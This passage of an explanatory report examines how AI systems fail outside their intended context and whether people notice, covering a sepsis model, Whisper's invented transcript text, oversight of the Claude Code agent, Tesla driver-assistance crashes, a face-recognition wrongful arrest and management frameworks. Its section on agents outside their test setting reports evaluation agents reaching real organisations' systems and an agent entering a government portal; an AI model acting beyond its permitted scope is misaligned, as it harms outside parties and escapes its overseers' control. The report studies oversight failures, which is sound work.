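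In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, according to Epic, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second. Some of the first group may have tested the model and found that it worked for their patients. But Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them locally, so some users may not learn of published evidence of a failure or act on it.

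### Signs of shift in a clinic

The pandemic was obvious to Michigan's committee, but most changes are harder to spot. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, lists changes that can make a medical model fail, with separate tasks for the clinicians who use it and the committee that oversees it. The table below gives some of these changes.

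| What changes | Example | What a clinician can report |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and laboratory tests | A more sensitive troponin test comes back positive in many conditions besides heart attacks | A new device or a new way of collecting data |
| Records software | A model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly got worse when the data management software changed | Scores that behave differently after an update |
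| Place of use | A model of rheumatoid arthritis went from an AUROC of 0.91 at a university hospital to 0.74 at a public one | Outputs that make less sense in the new setting |
| Treatment | Wider use of statins made predictions of heart disease inaccurate | Risks that seem consistently too high or too low |
| Working habits | Ink marks around a mole changed a melanoma program's specificity by up to 40% | Small changes in how colleagues work |
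| Definitions | Doctors adopted new criteria for sepsis | New guidelines or diagnostic terms |

Clinicians can report several of these without knowing whether any particular answer was wrong. A nurse who hears that the laboratory has changed its troponin test can report the change before it causes the model to make a mistake. This is better than waiting for suspicious outputs, because silent failures don't produce any.

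Other signs are of little use to an individual. A doctor would have to remember many predictions and learn what happened to each patient to notice that predicted risks are consistently too high, and the statin effect built up over years. When the intensive care unit changed its software, identical measurements entered the record in a subtly different form, which nobody at a bedside would have seen. Finlayson and colleagues also cite a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time at which a doctor ordered the test was more useful to a predictive model than the result. A hospital could therefore change its patients' risk scores just by moving its routine blood tests to another hour.

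Finlayson and colleagues assign the committee the tasks that require more than one person's experience: comparing the equipment a model expects with the equipment in the building, watching for statistical changes in inputs and outputs, and considering whether to run a model silently in a new setting before clinicians see its answers. To counter automation bias, however, they ask clinicians to understand the system's intended use and "strive to remain vigilant". Bainbridge's evidence suggests people cannot stay vigilant for long. The list draws on published failures and is a sensible guide to where to look, but it provides no evidence that clinicians who have it notice more problems.

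### Text that nobody spoke

Whisper, an OpenAI program that turns speech into text, often writes a sentence for a stretch of silence or background noise. The correct output is an empty transcript, since there is no speech to transcribe.

In 2024 Allison Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, a research archive of recordings on aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Of these inventions, 38% were explicitly harmful, such as those that described violence, made up associations or implied false authority. Whisper invented more text for speakers who paused for longer, and long pauses are a symptom of aphasia.

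The 1% rate is per clip, so the risk over a whole consultation is higher. If a consultation is as long as 30 clips and each has an independent 1% chance of containing an invention, the chance of at least one is 26%. The rate would presumably be lower for patients who speak without long pauses.

Tests with no speech give much higher figures. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025), researchers varied the type and length of the sounds they fed to Whisper. One of its larger versions, large-v3, produced text for 40.3% of the inputs, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The text often consisted of repeated acknowledgements, phrases typical of subtitles, or notes of applause. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*,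 Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) measured 86.88% for large-v3 on a different set of sounds, and 72.63% for a smaller version. The rate depends too heavily on the test for any of these figures to describe Whisper in general. They indicate that Whisper often fails to recognise when an input contains no speech, and the larger version's higher rate gives no reason to expect that increasing the model's size alone will fix this.

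Aparin and colleagues could also detect these inventions from patterns of activity inside Whisper. Those patterns could be used to warn users, but an ordinary transcript doesn't include them.

*Calm-Whisper* (2025) claims that reviewers can usually recognise and filter out invented text in transcripts of recorded speech. This is plausible for a note of applause in the middle of a medical consultation, but much less so for an ordinary sentence about a symptom or a drug, which a reviewer can identify as false only by listening to the recording or remembering the conversation.

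OpenAI advises against using Whisper in high-risk domains. In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems were nonetheless using a Whisper-based tool from the company Nabla to transcribe and summarise consultations. Nabla had adapted the model to medical language and knew that it could invent text. The company deleted the original audio, citing data safety.

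Deleting recordings protects patients' privacy, but it leaves only the doctor's and patient's memories to check the note against. If a doctor reads the note right after the visit, she may well notice a drug she never mentioned. If she reads it at the end of the day, after 20 other patients, a false detail may look like one she has forgotten. A colleague who opens the record a month later cannot check it. The hospital also cannot measure how often the tool invents text, because that requires comparing transcripts with recordings.

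Far more hospitals now use such tools, though many of the tools may not rely on Whisper. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed a 2025 survey in which 73% of American hospitals reported using AI to draft notes from recorded consultations. Whisper's errors may also appear in other speech recognisers, since developers have trained some of them, including Distil-Whisper, on Whisper's transcripts. These recognisers do not necessarily inherit the whole problem, as *Calm-Whisper* cites evidence that Distil-Whisper invents less text than Whisper in long recordings.

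### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

The doctor at least sees the finished note before she signs it, but the user of an agent, an AI system that can use tools to act on its own, must decide how many of its actions to look at. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can observe these decisions directly because its coding agent, Claude Code, asks users for permission and records what they do.

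In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, during about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop.

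Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. New users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same figures more sceptically, emphasising that experienced users grant much more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both interpretations fit the data because interruptions nearly doubled, but from a low level.

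The interruption rate is a weak measure of oversight. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If these shares are the same at every level of experience, users supplied context or a correction in about 1.6% of turns when they were new and 2.9% later. Experienced users may also interrupt slightly less often per action if their turns are longer. For example, if a new user's turns contain 10 actions each, interrupting 5% of them means one interruption per 200 actions. If an experienced user's turns contain 20, interrupting 9% of them means one per 222.

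The most experienced users also used the agent unusually often. Anthropic included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. Others may have stopped using the agent because they didn't trust it. Some of the apparent effect of experience could therefore come from differences between the people who stayed and the people who left.

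Whether less approval means less oversight depends on how well users were screening the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of requests for permission. This alone doesn't show carelessness, since most requests are for safe, routine commands. But the company also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on code in a test environment. Once per session, each tester received a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused.

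Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The attention-based theory of complacency predicts this pattern, though each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Nicolas Spatola, who studies how people judge with AI's help, describes a related result in a 2026 opinion piece, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. He writes that in his own experiments, people who had come to rely on a system that gave direct answers were later less able to detect even obvious errors.

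The 13.6% figure warrants caution because Anthropic published it to support replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in a low number. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose. But they knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, and the commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. A command that was harmless in most projects but destructive in the current one would have been harder to catch.

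If approval catches about one dangerous command in seven, and one in 20 late in a session, an experienced user who stops approving each command loses less protection than the word "approval" suggests. She may even be safer if she uses the time to watch what the agent is trying to do. Users seem to pay more attention to larger decisions, since they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. At that rate they are evidently reading the plans, though some rejections will reflect a change of mind rather than an error in the plan.

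However, interruptions can't replace approval for every action, because an interruption comes after the agent has started, which is too late if the action can't be undone. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions by agents that customers had built on its models were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. In the same data, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler. Approving every step is less practical in a long task, but a complex task also gives an agent more opportunities to meet a situation that neither its developers nor its user anticipated. People may therefore be less involved in the tasks where those situations are more common.

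Claude Code sometimes stops on its own to ask for clarification, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions could help a user who has stopped checking each step, provided they come at the right moments. Anthropic acknowledges that they may not.

None of these measurements shows what share of the agent's mistakes users caught. To find out, someone would have to examine a sample of completed sessions, identify the harmful actions independently, and check which ones the user had stopped.

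### How many organisations and workers check

Hospitals provide the most detailed survey evidence on whether organisations test the AI they use. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI*, from ONC, the US government office for health information technology, covers the 2024 edition of a survey by the American Hospital Association. The survey received responses from 2,253 hospitals (51% of those eligible). The figures below are for the 1,587 that used predictive AI, meaning models that classify patients or estimate risks.

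| What the hospital did | For at least some models | For all or most models | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Evaluated bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluated or monitored models after introducing them | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The first and last columns add up to 95% to 97%, so almost no hospital said that it did not check, and nearly all of those that didn't answer yes said they did not know. The survey went to hospital chief executives with a request that the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology complete it. If that person does not know whether anyone monitors the models, a doctor who suspects a problem may have trouble finding out whom to tell.

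The figures are higher than those in many other publications, partly because they count different things. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* reports that 61% of hospitals evaluate accuracy locally and 44% evaluate bias, apparently from the 2023 edition of the same survey. In that edition, 80% of hospitals had evaluated at least some models for accuracy and 63% had evaluated all or most of them, so the published 61% is close to the stricter count. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites one source in which 47.4% of hospitals had not assessed accuracy and another in which 70.7% had. The stricter count is more useful for judging whether hospitals would catch out-of-scope failures, because a hospital that tests only some of its models can learn nothing about the rest.

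Even the stricter count may be too high. The third row of the table combines evaluation with monitoring, so a hospital that tested its sepsis model once, a month after installing it, could truthfully answer yes. A single test would not have prepared Michigan for the pandemic. The hospitals that responded may also be better organised than the 49% that did not. ONC adjusted the results for size, ownership and location, but it could not adjust for how seriously hospitals take the subject.

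Larger hospitals and those that belong to a group were also more likely to evaluate accuracy and bias on their own patients. A small rural hospital may have no statistician, and its patients may differ more from those in the training data, which often come from large academic hospitals. Small rural hospitals may therefore be more likely to use a model outside its intended context and less likely to detect that they are doing so.

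These answers concern predictive AI, but hospitals have since quickly adopted generative AI, which produces text or other new content. Richwine and colleagues found that 77% of the 2,203 hospitals in the 2025 edition used it, compared with 32% a year earlier. A program that drafts notes or answers patients' messages is harder to test than a risk score because there is no single correct output to compare with.

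Surveys of workers outside medicine suggest that many do not always check AI output. In a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, published by the University of Melbourne and KPMG in 2025, 66% of employees who used AI said that they had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, also published in 2025, 27% of respondents whose organisations used generative AI said that employees reviewed all of its output before use.

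The two results are compatible, but neither measures how often individual workers check AI answers. The 66% includes people who skipped one check on a trivial email as well as people who never check anything. McKinsey's respondents described what other people in their organisation did, which they may not have known. Workers may also be reluctant to admit skipping checks that their employer requires.

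Workers describing their own checking can report the errors they caught but not the ones they missed, so someone who catches few errors may believe that the system makes few. They may also count a step as a check even if it catches very little. For example, most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment who let the dangerous command through could truthfully have said that they had approved every command themselves.

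## Investigations of accidents and wrongful decisions

Workers can't report the errors they missed, but investigators can sometimes reconstruct them from video, vehicle data and police files. They can establish what the input was, whether the system gave any signal, what the user did, and how long the organisation took to discover the error. Some of the best-documented cases involve Tesla's driver assistance and police searches with face recognition. In 2026 AI companies also disclosed incidents in which their agents acted outside their intended setting.

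### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. It relies entirely on cameras, and low sun, fog or dust can partly block their view. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, began an investigation after four crashes in such conditions. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002) in March 2026. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* describes an engineering analysis as the agency's highest level of investigation and often the last step before a recall.

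Every driver meets glare and fog, so it isn't obvious that they are outside FSD's intended context. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, calls them relatively common. The agency counts only conditions that the car cannot clear for itself, which generally excludes rain that the wipers can handle and darkness that the headlights can. The letter also quotes public claims that FSD has hardly any limits. When someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". If Musk's statement describes the permitted use, drivers may use FSD in fog, but the crashes suggest that the system cannot always handle it.

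Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone in mid-2021, and added software to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver. This software serves roughly the same purpose as an out-of-distribution detector for other models. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, it either failed to detect that the cameras were impaired or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

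An alert at the last moment is little use. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 31 metres a second. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake will travel 78 metres before the car starts to slow down, and about 70 more before it stops. If fog hides everything beyond 100 metres, the system has to warn her about the fog, because a warning given only once it detects an obstacle would come too late.

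Drivers can also miss an alert when the system does issue one. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether anyone tested how this affected drivers' ability to notice the alert and respond. A driver who is looking elsewhere is less likely to notice a silent yellow message. But people learn to ignore alarms that sound too often, so a quieter alert could have been a reasonable choice if many of the earlier alerts were false.

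Setting the detector's threshold involves the same trade-off. The agency has asked Tesla what it did to reduce false detections of poor visibility, which can make the car slow down for no reason, and whether this made the system miss more cases where visibility really was poor. Suppose that visibility is poor in 100 of every 10,000 minutes of driving. A detector that catches 90% of the poor minutes and raises a false alarm in 5% of the clear ones produces 90 correct warnings and 495 false alarms. If Tesla raised the threshold so that the false alarm rate fell to 1% and the detection rate to 60%, drivers would get 99 false alarms, but the number of poor minutes without a warning would rise from 10 to 40. Drivers would probably prefer the second version, because they would notice the drop in false alarms but not the increase in missed warnings.

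NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was their job to intervene. A driver can see fog but may not know how much it impairs the system. Tesla's publicity gave drivers little reason to suspect that it does. Tesla told customers in one post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and in another that it isn't limited to specific conditions. Tesla states in small print at the bottom of its FSD web page that drivers must actively supervise the system.

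The same glare could also disable the check on the driver. Tesla monitors drivers' attention mainly with a camera in the cabin. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, the owner's manual warns that this monitoring does not activate in poor lighting or when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. People put on sunglasses when the sun is low and bright, which is when glare is most likely to impair the forward cameras. Two seemingly independent safeguards can therefore fail for the same reason, though NHTSA does not report that this happened in any of the nine crashes.

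Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 seven months later, on 27 June 2024. According to NHTSA, it began developing an update to the degradation detector the next day. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that preparing the report prompted the update. NHTSA (2025) has also opened an audit of Tesla's late crash reports. Tesla attributed the delays to a data collection problem that it said it had fixed. In the visibility case, Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, so investigators believe it may have reported too few.

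Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The update may not have prevented those three, and it presumably would not have changed the other six. Tesla has also announced "direct photon counting", a way of processing camera data that it says eliminates the problem with glare. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update to the detector or which cars had it.

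The investigation remains open. NHTSA's July letter contains 24 requests, with answers due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gives Tesla six more weeks, until 23 September, to answer eight of them, including those on the details of individual crashes and the history of its alerts to drivers. A Digital Trends article written after a crash in mid-October lists no later step in the case. Most of Tesla's side of the argument isn't public. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that the company claimed confidentiality for an entire reply, and Transport Topics reported that it did not immediately answer a request for comment on the upgrade. Tesla may have a defence, but outsiders can't yet assess it.

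### Autopilot on roads with cross traffic

American investigators had already disagreed with Tesla about who should keep a driver-assistance system within its operational design domain (ODD). The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but can't make rules, examined two fatal crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system. A Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing the highway near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, and another did the same in Delray Beach, Florida, in March 2019. Tesla had designed Autopilot for roads without cross traffic but let drivers switch it on elsewhere.

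Neither car's system warned that the road was unsuitable, and neither driver seems to have been watching. In the Williston crash, Autopilot had been active for 37 minutes, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. In Delray Beach, the driver switched Autopilot on about ten seconds before the crash, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for most of those ten seconds. Long exposure to a reliable machine may help explain the Williston driver's inattention, but it can explain the Delray Beach driver's only if that driver had become complacent on earlier trips.

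After the Williston crash, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers prevent their systems from operating outside the conditions they were designed for. Tesla replied that such limits don't apply to driver assistance because the driver decides where it is acceptable to use it. In its 2020 report on the Delray Beach crash, the NTSB said that Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to suitable conditions had contributed to the crash.

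Tesla's position has some logic, since a driver can see crossroads and remains legally responsible. But she can obey a limit only if she knows and remembers it, and Autopilot's behaviour would not remind her, because it would follow the lane past a junction just as it did on a motorway and she would usually arrive safely. The car could have enforced this limit with a map. A limit on use in fog is harder to enforce because maps don't show fog, and the car has to detect it with cameras that fog impairs.

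NHTSA, which can order recalls, opened its own Autopilot investigation in 2021 after 11 crashes at emergency scenes marked by lights, flares or cones. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million vehicles. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) notes that Tesla conceded in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient" in some circumstances. Digital Trends reports that the company nevertheless disagreed with the agency's analysis. A software update made the alerts more prominent and suspended Autosteer, the steering function, for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. By April 2024 NHTSA was investigating whether this was enough, because some updated cars had crashed. Digital Trends points out that a high recall completion rate shows only that the cars received the fix.

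### A wrongful arrest in Detroit

Detroit police had months, rather than the seconds a driver has, to notice that a face recognition program had identified the wrong man, but they still arrested him.

A face recognition program converts each face into a list of numbers and ranks the photographs in a database by how close their numbers are to those of a "probe" image. The best programs make very few mistakes with well-lit frontal portraits, but they do worse with stills from surveillance cameras, which are often blurred, dark or taken from above. The program returns the most similar faces even when the culprit isn't in the database, unless the operator sets a minimum similarity score.

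In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a shop in Detroit. The New York Times reported in 2020 that the Michigan State Police searched a database with a poor still from the shop's security video, and the program returned an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft. In their report to Detroit, the state police warned in bold capitals that the document was "not a positive identification" and was not probable cause for arrest.

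The Detroit detectives made some attempt to heed the warning by putting Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showing it to a security contractor, who picked him. But she had seen only a video of the theft, the same one that supplied the program's image, so she was comparing his photograph with the image the program had already used. The detectives treated her choice as a second piece of evidence, though it largely repeated the first. Radiologists in Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues' experiment made a similar mistake with AI predictions.

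Such a line-up can mislead even with a real eyewitness. Suppose that 100 searches each produce one suspect, who is the culprit in 30 cases and an innocent lookalike in 70. If witnesses pick the culprit 80% of the time, they make 24 correct identifications. If the innocent suspects looked no more like the culprit than anyone else in the line-up, witnesses might pick them 10% of the time, adding seven wrong identifications, and 77% of all identifications would be right. But the program chose these suspects because they resemble the culprit. If witnesses pick them 50% of the time, there are 35 wrong identifications, and only 41% of the total are right. A detective who relies on experience with ordinary line-ups will overestimate how reliable these identifications are.

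Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. During the interview he held the still beside his face, and a detective said the computer must have got it wrong. The police could have made the same comparison before the arrest, in a few seconds and with no knowledge of software, but they apparently had less reason to look closely once they had a name and a line-up that seemed to confirm it.

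Some probe images are much further from the intended context than a blurred still. In a 2019 report, Clare Garvie of Georgetown University described how New York police got no useful result from a picture of a man stealing beer. A detective thought the man looked like the actor Woody Harrelson, so the police searched with a photograph of Harrelson instead and arrested someone from the results. Garvie also found that officers edited probe images, for example by replacing an open mouth with a closed one from another person's photograph. The program cannot report that part of a face belongs to someone else, and a clear composite may even score higher than an unedited but blurred photograph.

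In other cases, police made an arrest despite plainly visible evidence against the match. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her in 2023 for a recent carjacking, although the victim had not described a pregnant woman. In 2025 the New York Times reported that New York police had arrested Trevis Williams even though he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. These cases fit the view that automation bias can lead people to discount evidence in front of them, because comparing two heights takes very little effort. But a victim had also picked each of them from a set of photographs, so the officers may have been trusting a witness as much as a program.

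In January 2025 the Washington Post counted eight known wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition matches. It concluded that police could probably have ruled out most of these people with ordinary work such as checking alibis and comparing tattoos. Trevis Williams's case became public later, so the known total is now at least nine. The true number must be higher, because police don't always disclose that a search led to an arrest, and it takes a determined defendant, a lawyer or a reporter to find out.

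The fullest reform came from Robert Williams's lawsuit. In 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and to change its rules. Its police may no longer arrest anyone on a face recognition match alone, or take a match straight to a line-up without other evidence that links the person to the crime. The line-up rule is important because the detectives had satisfied the written caution by going straight to a line-up. The caution described what the match was not, without specifying what would count as independent evidence.

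### AI agents outside their test setting

An AI agent can act outside its intended environment without anything unusual appearing in its input. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that evaluations of its models had reached the systems of real organisations, in incidents dating back to April. The evaluations relied on the assumption that the models were acting only within a test, which was false because of a misconfiguration. In June an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government portal, and OpenAI did not learn of this until August.

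In these cases, the same command can be a legitimate exercise or an out-of-scope intrusion, depending on who owns the target computer. Test designers try to make practice targets look real, so a model has limited evidence to tell them apart from real ones, and an out-of-distribution detector would be unlikely to flag a real one. The people who set up the test know which addresses belong to it, but they will catch an intrusion only if they check those addresses against the ones the agent accessed.

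The delays suggest that nobody was making this comparison as the agents worked. OpenAI's agent entered the portal in June and the company learned of it in August, a delay of about one to three months. For Anthropic, up to four months passed between the first incident and the disclosure, though the company may have noticed the problem well before announcing it.

Delay in discovering a mistake is more serious for an agent than for a single wrong diagnosis, because an organisation may repeat the agent's mistake automatically. If a company runs a misconfigured test twice a week and discovers the error after 15 weeks, it will have run the test 30 times. A user who watched one run might see an agent competently doing what she had asked, and more such runs could reassure her. Users of Claude Code might be in a similar position if they connected it to a live database that they mistook for a copy.

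### From cases to rates

These investigations explain how a failure happened in more detail than any experiment described so far, but they can't show how common such failures are. To estimate a failure rate, we would need to divide the nine crashes by the distance driven with FSD engaged in poor visibility, not by the 3.2 million vehicles, most of which may seldom use FSD in fog. If drivers covered two billion miles with FSD while the nine crashes occurred, and visibility was poor for 1% of that distance, there would have been one crash per 222 million miles overall but one per 2.2 million miles in poor visibility. If Tesla identified only half of the crashes, the second figure would be one per 1.1 million.

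Even that figure would need a comparison with people driving without FSD, who also crash more in fog. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help, though the request doesn't separate clear weather from poor visibility. Tesla's published statistics are a weak substitute. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports, based on a Reuters review, that the company gave regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands its own safety figures, which researchers consider misleading.

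Case reports also can't show how often users notice a problem in time, because investigators normally start from accidents. Suppose that 1,000 drivers meet dangerous glare while using FSD. If 990 take over and nine of the other ten crash, investigators will examine nine crashes in which nobody intervened in time. They would see the same nine crashes if only ten drivers had met the glare and none had taken over, so they can't tell from the crashes whether nearly all users were alert or none were.

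The cases that become public are a biased sample of the bad outcomes. Robert Williams could show that he was not the man in the video, but an innocent person with no alibi may accept a plea bargain and never be counted. Companies that search their agents' records for intrusions will find more than companies that don't, and will look worse if they publish the results. A long list of disclosed incidents may therefore reflect better monitoring.

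Some facts may also remain in dispute. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a closed section of a California motorway and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD engaged. Digital Trends cautions that nobody has independently confirmed this. The driver has a reason to blame the software, while the manufacturer has the opposite incentive and holds much of the data. Investigators have to judge between them already knowing the outcome, which can make a warning sign look more obvious than it was at the time.

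A single well-documented case can still refute a general claim. Williams's arrest shows that a prominent written caution is not always enough, and the Delray Beach crash shows that a driver may use a system on an unsuitable road even when the manufacturer's instructions exclude it. Neither case shows how often cautions and instructions work, which would require examining cases regardless of how they ended. Detroit's settlement partly meets this need with an audit of all cases since 2017 in which the city's police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. The audit could show how many of those warrants lacked independent evidence, including warrants for people who turned out to be guilty.

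## What management frameworks and laws require

Detroit changed its face recognition rules only after a wrongful arrest and a lawsuit. Legislators, regulators and standards bodies try to set such rules before anyone is harmed. Their documents describe what organisations are supposed to do about out-of-scope inputs, but not what happens in practice. Many hospitals, for instance, do not evaluate all of their models.

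A framework or law can address four steps in preventing undetected failures: keeping unsuitable inputs out, having the system warn users, helping users recognise failures, and having the organisation monitor for them. If it omits one of these steps, an organisation can comply fully and still miss a failure.

### The AI Hazard Management framework

Schnitzer and colleagues, engineers at Siemens and the Technical University of Munich, designed their framework for teams building AI systems. They define an AI hazard as an underlying cause of a system's failure to maintain its intended functionality. The idea comes partly from machinery safety, where European law lists hazards that manufacturers must consider, and their framework lists 24 for AI.

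A team works through three steps at each stage of a project, from scoping to maintenance:

- Identification. The team selects the hazards that can arise at that stage, removes those that don't matter for the application, and records its reasons.
- Assessment. The team chooses a measure for each remaining hazard and decides what level is acceptable. Some hazards, such as a developer's poor choice of model, have no numerical measure. For these, the developer writes down the reasons for each decision and a second person reviews them.
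- Treatment. The team reduces any hazard that exceeds the acceptable level and then measures again, because a remedy for one hazard can make another worse.

The team repeats these steps until every hazard is acceptable or it concludes that some cannot be made acceptable. If some cannot, the developer needs to know about the remaining risk and add other safeguards.

The framework also classifies each hazard along three axes. The life cycle stage determines when to deal with it. The mode determines how: technical hazards have numerical measures, socio-technical ones such as discrimination also require judgements about social values, and procedural ones arise from what people do during development. The level separates the AI system, meaning the software, from the AI application, which also includes the hardware and surroundings. These are the hazards most relevant to out-of-scope inputs:

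| Hazard | Life cycle stage | Mode | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate specification of the operational design domain (ODD) | All except modelling | Procedural | Application |
| Inappropriate degree of automation | Scoping, deployment, monitoring | Procedural | Application |
| Inappropriate transparency to end users | Scoping, deployment, monitoring | Procedural | Application |
| Unreliability on rare or ambiguous inputs | Modelling | Technical | System |
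| Missing or faulty confidence levels | Modelling | Technical | System |
| Data in use that differ unexpectedly from the test data | Deployment | Technical | Application |
| Data drift and concept drift | Monitoring | Technical | System |

The list covers three of the four steps fairly well. By specifying the ODD, a team learns which inputs to keep out. Checking confidence levels improves the system's signals, and looking for drift gives the team a way to detect failures later. But none of the 24 hazards is the user's failure to notice that an input is outside the intended context. Transparency comes closest, and Schnitzer and colleagues value it because it increases users' trust, though users who trust a system more may also check it less.

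Schnitzer and colleagues call their list of hazards initial. They compiled it for one industrial application and plan to extend it. However, their definition of a hazard makes it easy to leave out a user's failure to notice a wrong answer, because that failure did not cause the system to give the answer.

### The power-grid example

Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate the framework with a system that detects high-impedance ground faults, in which a small current leaks from a power line to the ground and can start a wildfire. Even specialists find these faults difficult to identify. The system uses a neural network to detect them from measurements of voltage and current over time. When it detects a fault, it alerts a person, who decides what to do.

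The researchers considered four hazards. They dismissed discrimination because the system uses only electrical measurements. To test robustness, they would add simulated disturbances to the data, set a maximum acceptable drop in performance, and retrain the model if the drop exceeded that limit. The other two hazards, transparency to users and data drift, are more relevant to out-of-scope inputs.

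The remedy for a lack of transparency is a dashboard that reports what the system is doing. When the system predicts a fault, the operator can see the measurements that led to the prediction, which could help her reject a false alarm. The dashboard would help much less with a fault that the system missed, because no alert would prompt her to look. She would also have to find the fault in measurements that specialists struggle to interpret, which is the contradiction that Bainbridge described.

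If a company installs the system on another grid, where temperature and humidity may differ, engineers can address the drift by retraining the system on data from the new location. To detect unforeseen changes, they periodically compare a sample of recent data with the training data and, if the difference is large, take action such as retraining.

Periodic data comparisons would probably catch a lasting change but could miss a brief one. Suppose engineers compare the data once a month, and a two-day heatwave pushes the measurements outside the training range. Only about 7% of that month's data would be unusual, perhaps too little to count as drift. Even if the comparison detected the change, the heatwave could have ended weeks earlier. An out-of-distribution detector that scored each measurement could warn the operator while the system was unreliable.

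Schnitzer and colleagues write that the example showed the framework's effectiveness. They simulated the process by interviewing the project's lead data scientist and domain expert for a total of four hours. This suggests that a team can follow the framework and find sensible remedies, but it provides no evidence that operators would catch more faults as a result.

### NIST and ISO

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and is now revising it. Organisations can choose whether to use it and which parts to adopt. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups its recommendations under four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. Mapping means establishing the context in which an organisation will use a system. One listed benefit of mapping is "recognition of when systems are not functional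 within or out of their intended context", which is almost exactly what users in the experiments and accidents failed to achieve.

Several numbered provisions bear on knowledge limits, human roles and monitoring:

- Map 2.2: document the system's "knowledge limits" and how people may use and oversee its output, in enough detail to help them make decisions.
- Map 3.4 and 3.5: define, assess and document processes for operators' proficiency and for human oversight.
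- Govern 3.2: define the different roles and responsibilities of people who work with AI systems and people who oversee them.
- Measure 2.5: document the limits on how far the system's performance generalises beyond the conditions in which its makers developed it.
- Measure 2.6: demonstrate that the system "can fail safely, particularly if made to operate beyond its knowledge limits".
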